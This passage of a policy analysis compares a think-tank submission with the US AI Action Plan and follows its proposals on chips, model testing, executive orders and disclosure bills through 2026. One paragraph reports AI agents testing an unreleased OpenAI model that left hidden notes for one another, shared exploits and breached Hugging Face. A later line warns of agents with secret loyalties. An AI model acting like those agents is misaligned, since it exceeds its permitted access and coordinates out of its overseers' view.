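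The submission and the plan differ most on what American developers must tell the government. The White House accepted much of Hammond's reasoning. Its plan describes the risks in American frontier models as "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have, and Hammond had made a similar point about models that anyone can download. But the plan contains no duty to report and no Operations Center. It directs intelligence agencies to collect information only on foreign frontier projects, so the government would still depend on American companies to volunteer information about their own.

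A likely reason for this omission is that a reporting duty would have revived part of the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The plan's reliance on existing powers can't explain it, because Hammond wanted the president to use a power he already had, section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

The plan also omits copyright. Hammond had urged the government to "zealously defend" fair use for AI training as a matter of national security. Trump took much the same position in his speech launching the plan, saying that paying for every piece of training data was "not doable", but his remark didn't commit any agency to act. Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee, who reported the remark for Brookings, thought the omission was probably meant to avoid a political fight.

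The plan also omits Hammond's proposal for a systematic review of how the government could use AI for mass surveillance under its existing powers. It addresses privacy by protecting scientific data and requiring agencies to follow privacy law when they choose AI models, but it mentions surveillance only in a complaint about Chinese companies' influence on international standards. This is a practical problem because the plan would put AI into many more government offices without a review of what officials could then monitor.

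### What the White House added

Several of the plan's best-known measures have no counterpart in the submission. Under the plan, agencies would consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding, and limit the funding if those laws might make it less effective. The government would also buy language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias". Hammond had complained about political correctness in AI but had not proposed a rule for contractors.

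The White House also wanted industry groups to assemble "full-stack" export packages, which combine chips, models and applications for sale to allies. It proposed a research program on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, because even experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. The submission discusses what models can do but doesn't cover how they work inside.

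To guard against biological weapons, the White House was willing to impose requirements on federally funded research institutions, though not on AI companies. The institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce the rule rather than accept promises. Hammond wanted to measure whether AI models could help someone make such a weapon, whereas the screening rule makes the materials harder to get. The two measures would work well together, since screening still helps when a dangerous model goes undetected.

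### The Foundation's response

The Foundation for American Innovation published Hammond's response to the plan on 24 July, the day after its release. He called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction" and "a breath of fresh air" compared with Biden's order and European regulation. He said it agreed with his own submission on scientific data, automated laboratories, focused research organizations and open-source AI. He credited colleagues in two other areas, saying that the export packages echoed the paper "The Closing Window to Win" and that many of the permitting and land measures reflected the work of Thomas Hochman, the Foundation's director of infrastructure policy.

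Hammond named one possible "major omission" in the section on free speech: a strategy for protecting privacy and civil liberties. He also repeated his call for a surveillance review. He was more diplomatic about the plan's lack of a reporting duty, which left the leading AI companies able to omit or delay relevant information. He described basic monitoring of these companies as his longstanding "primary recommendation" and acknowledged that they had been good about sharing information voluntarily, but wrote that omitting or delaying it "shouldn't even be an option".

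He also gave a generous reading of the proposed information-sharing center in the Department of Homeland Security, which he expected to bring the government prompt incident reports from AI companies. The plan describes the center more narrowly, as a way for operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings about AI security threats, and that description does not require developers to report what their newest models can do.

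### The question of influence

Ball is the main reason to suspect a direct link between the two documents. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball* calls him the AI Action Plan's "primary staff drafter", though the plan's official authors are Kratsios, the White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. Dille, an editor at the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that Ball had briefly been a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation before he joined OSTP in mid-April 2025. Ball returned to the think tank as a senior fellow on 11 August. In its *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025), Graves said he was thrilled to have Ball "rejoin the team".

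Ball probably already knew Hammond's views and may have shared many of them. That would be influence by Hammond, but not by the submission, which he filed a month before Ball reached the White House. A first draft of the plan was complete by late April or early May, only weeks after Ball arrived (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025, *Scaling Laws*). Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of the underlying research before taking the job.

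Ball used the public comments and called them "essential" in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He found a few of them extremely useful, citing detailed advice on power for data centers as an example. Hammond had covered that subject, but so had many others. Ball also said he had turned down many great ideas from the comments to keep the plan short. He didn't mention Hammond's submission in either interview, but the terms of the request didn't require him to credit it.

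Other organizations' recommendations also overlap with the plan. IAPS had asked for a study of location verification, and IFP for NEPA exclusions. The Center for Data Innovation (2025) wanted standard contract terms to speed up government purchases of AI. Michael Depp of CNAS, a national security think tank, noted a parallel between the plan's tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and his organization's March submission. *Trump's Plan for AI*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the plan incorporates many of the respondents' recommendations. That is good evidence that the comments mattered as a group, but it doesn't show which ones did.

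Unusual proposals would be better evidence of the submission's influence than popular ones, because fewer people could have suggested them. The Operations Center, the use of section 705 and the certification of American open models were among Hammond's most distinctive ideas, but none of them is in the plan, which counts against such influence.

The wording of the two documents is most similar in the section on workers. Both include guidance on who counts as a dislocated worker, the use of states' "rapid response" programs to teach new skills, and pilots under the same workforce law. Ball or a colleague may have taken that combination from Hammond. But the Labor Department's own officials could easily have suggested the same three measures. The department already had these tools, and Ball sent each agency the recommendations that concerned it and revised them with its staff until July.

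## What had become of the proposals by December 2026

### Chips

Hammond wanted export controls on Nvidia's H20, and the government imposed them within a month. Nvidia told investors that since 9 April 2025 it had needed a license to sell the chip to China, because the government feared the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In mid-July, a week before the Action Plan came out, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses.

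Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended the reversal by saying that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected that the H20 runs trained models better than anything China makes. Hammond had wanted to restrict it for the same reason. Lutnick's argument depends on sales of American chips holding back Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which is doubtful because Beijing was supporting those suppliers anyway and discouraging companies from buying the H20. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

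In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The H200 computes several times faster than the H20 and has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with the H20's 4.0. Trump said the sales would support American jobs, but he did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it reviews H200 applications case by case. Exporters must have the chips tested in the United States and may ship at most half as many to China as they sell to American customers. The administration thus raised the limit on what China could buy, which Hammond had wanted to lower.

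On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Dropping the rule removed the exemption for small orders that smugglers could have exploited, but also the caps on large orders. Without those caps, exporters had less reason to accept the location checks that Hammond wanted to try out.

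Congress took up some of Hammond's other ideas. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips, but neither chamber had passed it by the start of 2026. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips over the internet as well as shipments, and sent it to the Senate. The same month Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million to about $235 million. The increase is larger than the $25 million a year Hammond had requested, but it covers the whole bureau, and his request was for computer systems.

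### Power and science

The permitting order that Trump signed with the Action Plan covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million. That threshold is far below the 5 GW clusters Hammond had in mind, so the order helps many more projects, though it does less for the largest ones. The day after Trump signed it, the Energy Department named four of its sites for private data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

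The department aimed to have data centers running on its land by the end of 2027, so an empty site in December 2026 would not mean the policy had failed. There is also little evidence yet that it has succeeded. The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* credits the order with making permitting faster but does not say by how much.

Hammond's science proposals fared better. On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together companies, universities, the Energy Department's national laboratories and 15 federal agencies to use AI in research. Trump also ordered the department to review its capacity for robotic laboratories, which Hammond had wanted it to build.

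When the department asked for advice on carrying out the mission, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* repeated several of the 2025 ideas. It called autonomous laboratories the top priority for AI systems that improve themselves through science, because a model could plan an experiment, run it and learn from the result. It recommended focused research organizations as partners alongside commercial AI developers. It also asked for incentives to publish failed experiments. A model trained only on published successes will be too optimistic about what works, and the response cited estimates that about 80% of null results are never published.

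On openness, however, the Foundation had moved away from Hammond's earlier position. In 2025 he wanted free access to every federally funded paper and a data-sharing plan in every grant. In the new comment, the Foundation proposes a scientific data consortium that would give American companies access first and close allies access later, and would screen foreign nationals. The two positions are compatible if the papers are open and the department's own datasets are not, but the priority has shifted from spreading knowledge to keeping an advantage. The Foundation also describes the need to clean and label data as "now minimal", whereas Hammond had cited an estimate of about $100 million for preparing the department's data. It still wants common data formats, so some of that expense would remain.

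### What the government can see

CAISI has done much of the testing of foreign models that Hammond wanted. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, a date given in a letter by Senator Ted Budd (2026). The publications list of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also includes evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, and of two models that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released that summer. CAISI has worked with its British counterpart and agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models that the government might buy.

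American companies cooperate with CAISI voluntarily. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A month later the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials responsible. The later assessments of Z.ai's models show that any such ban was incomplete. CAISI could test those models without access to a company's secrets because their weights are public.

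Funding remains a constraint on CAISI. Federal Budget IQ reports that the 2026 appropriations agreement provides "up to $10,000,000" for the center. The Institute for Progress puts the year's total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Action Plan assigned it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, put the need at close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

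The effects of limited capacity became clear in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. The Institute for Progress found that weeks after Mythos came out, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it. This supports Hammond's argument for continuous monitoring, though a monitoring center would have helped only if it passed its findings to the agencies that needed them.

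### The June order and the unpublished framework

Trump responded on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

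The order adopts one of Hammond's main ideas, defining frontier models by what they can do rather than by the computation used to train them. But it measures only cyber capabilities, while he was also concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is also voluntary and doesn't invoke section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which his plan relied on. The order states that it authorizes no compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. That wording would not stop a president from later adding a duty to report, which is none of these.

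Leading AI companies agreed to a framework for these reviews at the White House in early August, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan's reporting in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) suggests that the framework covers only closed models and asks companies to submit them when they are nearly ready to launch. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump in September asking him to release the framework. Hammond, by contrast, had proposed a public tracker of the best test results.

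Reviewing a model just before launch would also be too late to catch an incident during its development. OpenAI researchers described how AI agents testing an unreleased model had begun leaving one another notes in an internal software repository in early May. The agents went on to share partial exploits and divide up the work, in what became a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. Hammond's plan for developers to provide up-to-date information might have given earlier warning, but only if it had required them to report on models they use internally.

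Free-market critics still object now that the reviews are voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. His claim is harder to judge because the process is secret, and outsiders can't tell what happens to a company that declines. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, which would pressure companies to take part even without a legal duty.

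### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows his order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The force resembles the Operations Center that Hammond proposed in that it puts an intelligence official in charge of coordinating several agencies, but the two are otherwise not very similar.

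Hammond's center would have monitored frontier AI around the clock. Trump gave the Force the broader task of coordinating federal policy to keep America ahead and reaching out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have.

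The announced members of the Super Intelligence Force are senior officials with other jobs. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and says that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Such a group can settle disputes between agencies, which an operations room staffed by analysts could not, but it would need its own staff to follow AI development day and night.

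The largest difference is in access to company information. Section 705 would have let Hammond's center compel companies to answer. Trump announced the Force a week after AI executives signed a voluntary accord under which, as Fortune put it, they would effectively police themselves. Clayton may be able to use intelligence collected abroad, but he would depend on American developers to share information about their unreleased work voluntarily.

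### Bills on disclosure

Congress had still not created a general duty for frontier developers to disclose information to the federal government. California, New York and Illinois had passed their own frontier AI laws by late August 2026, when the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* compared them with a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act. In mid-November, the center's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* still described the direction of federal law as undecided.

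The House draft, like the state laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hammond had used this threshold, which comes from Biden's order, in 2023 and then abandoned it. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which protects small companies but doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

The case against the threshold has become stronger since Hammond made it. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have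 CAISI write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities, which is close to Hammond's proposal. The June order already works this way, but its test is classified, so developers can't easily predict the result. Anyone can check whether a model exceeds a fixed number of operations, although that is a cruder measure.

Other proposals differ on who should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency; Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The White House's legislative proposal would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to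 DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). Hammond didn't specifically ask for this disclosure in the 2025 text, but an early-warning center would need this information more than most.

### Did weak AGI arrive in 2026?

Hammond's urgency rested partly on forecasts that weak AGI, which could largely replace human work at computers, might arrive as early as 2026. Two sets of results from November 2026 seem to conflict on whether it had arrived.

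METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The task length was around an hour in March 2025, when Hammond filed his submission. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

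For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

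The results are compatible because METR and Epoch measured different things. METR's 27-hour figure covers tasks with checkable answers, and a model at that level still fails half of them. Epoch's tasks, like much office work, require judgment about what matters and when the work is good enough. Epoch is also a single employer with demanding standards, so its results don't show that AI can't replace workers elsewhere. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

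By Hammond's definition, the forecast was early but not foolish. AI can do a large part of some computer-based jobs, especially programming, but the evidence doesn't show that it can replace most such work. The deadline for his own prediction, that AI would probably surpass people in most cognitive domains within a year or two, is March 2027. The pace METR measured makes his call for early monitoring look prudent, even though the strongest version of the forecast has not come true.

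### The Foundation since August 2025

The Foundation has since put more effort into limiting government power. In June 2026 it launched Frontier Legal Defense, a program to challenge government overreach on AI. This could conflict with Hammond's wish to make developers disclose information, but a narrow reporting duty with clear legal limits would fit both aims. The program also works on copyright, which the Action Plan left out. In October it published an amicus brief (a non-party's argument to the court) in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

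By then the Foundation had a direct personal link to OpenAI. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reports that Ball joined the company on 6 July 2026 to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that advises its leaders on frontier AI policy. He kept a fellowship at the Foundation. This link is relevant to readers of the Foundation's work on OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the company influenced the brief. The Foundation had taken a strong position on AI and copyright more than a year before Ball's move.

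On 2 November Hammond renamed the Foundation's AI program "Super Intelligence Policy". In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he argued that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from spam filters to language models, and that the most capable systems need a separate policy. He recommended that the current and future administrations make the same distinction. He also released a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on web pages.

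Hammond called current frontier models superintelligent "by any commonsense definition", meaning persistent agents that exceed human experts along "multiple dimensions". This is an easier test than his 2025 one for AGI, which required AI to match experts in arbitrary domains. A model that excels at mathematics and hacking can pass the newer test even if it fails at Epoch's research tasks.

The Foundation's staff still argue for much of the 2025 agenda, most clearly on science. In his November post, Hammond describes superintelligence as a question of "national readiness". He also warns against putting untested agents on government systems because they might have "secret loyalties", which extends his earlier concern about hidden backdoors. He does not repeat his call for compulsory reporting or an Operations Center in that post, although in July 2025 he had called basic monitoring of the leading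 AI companies his "primary recommendation".
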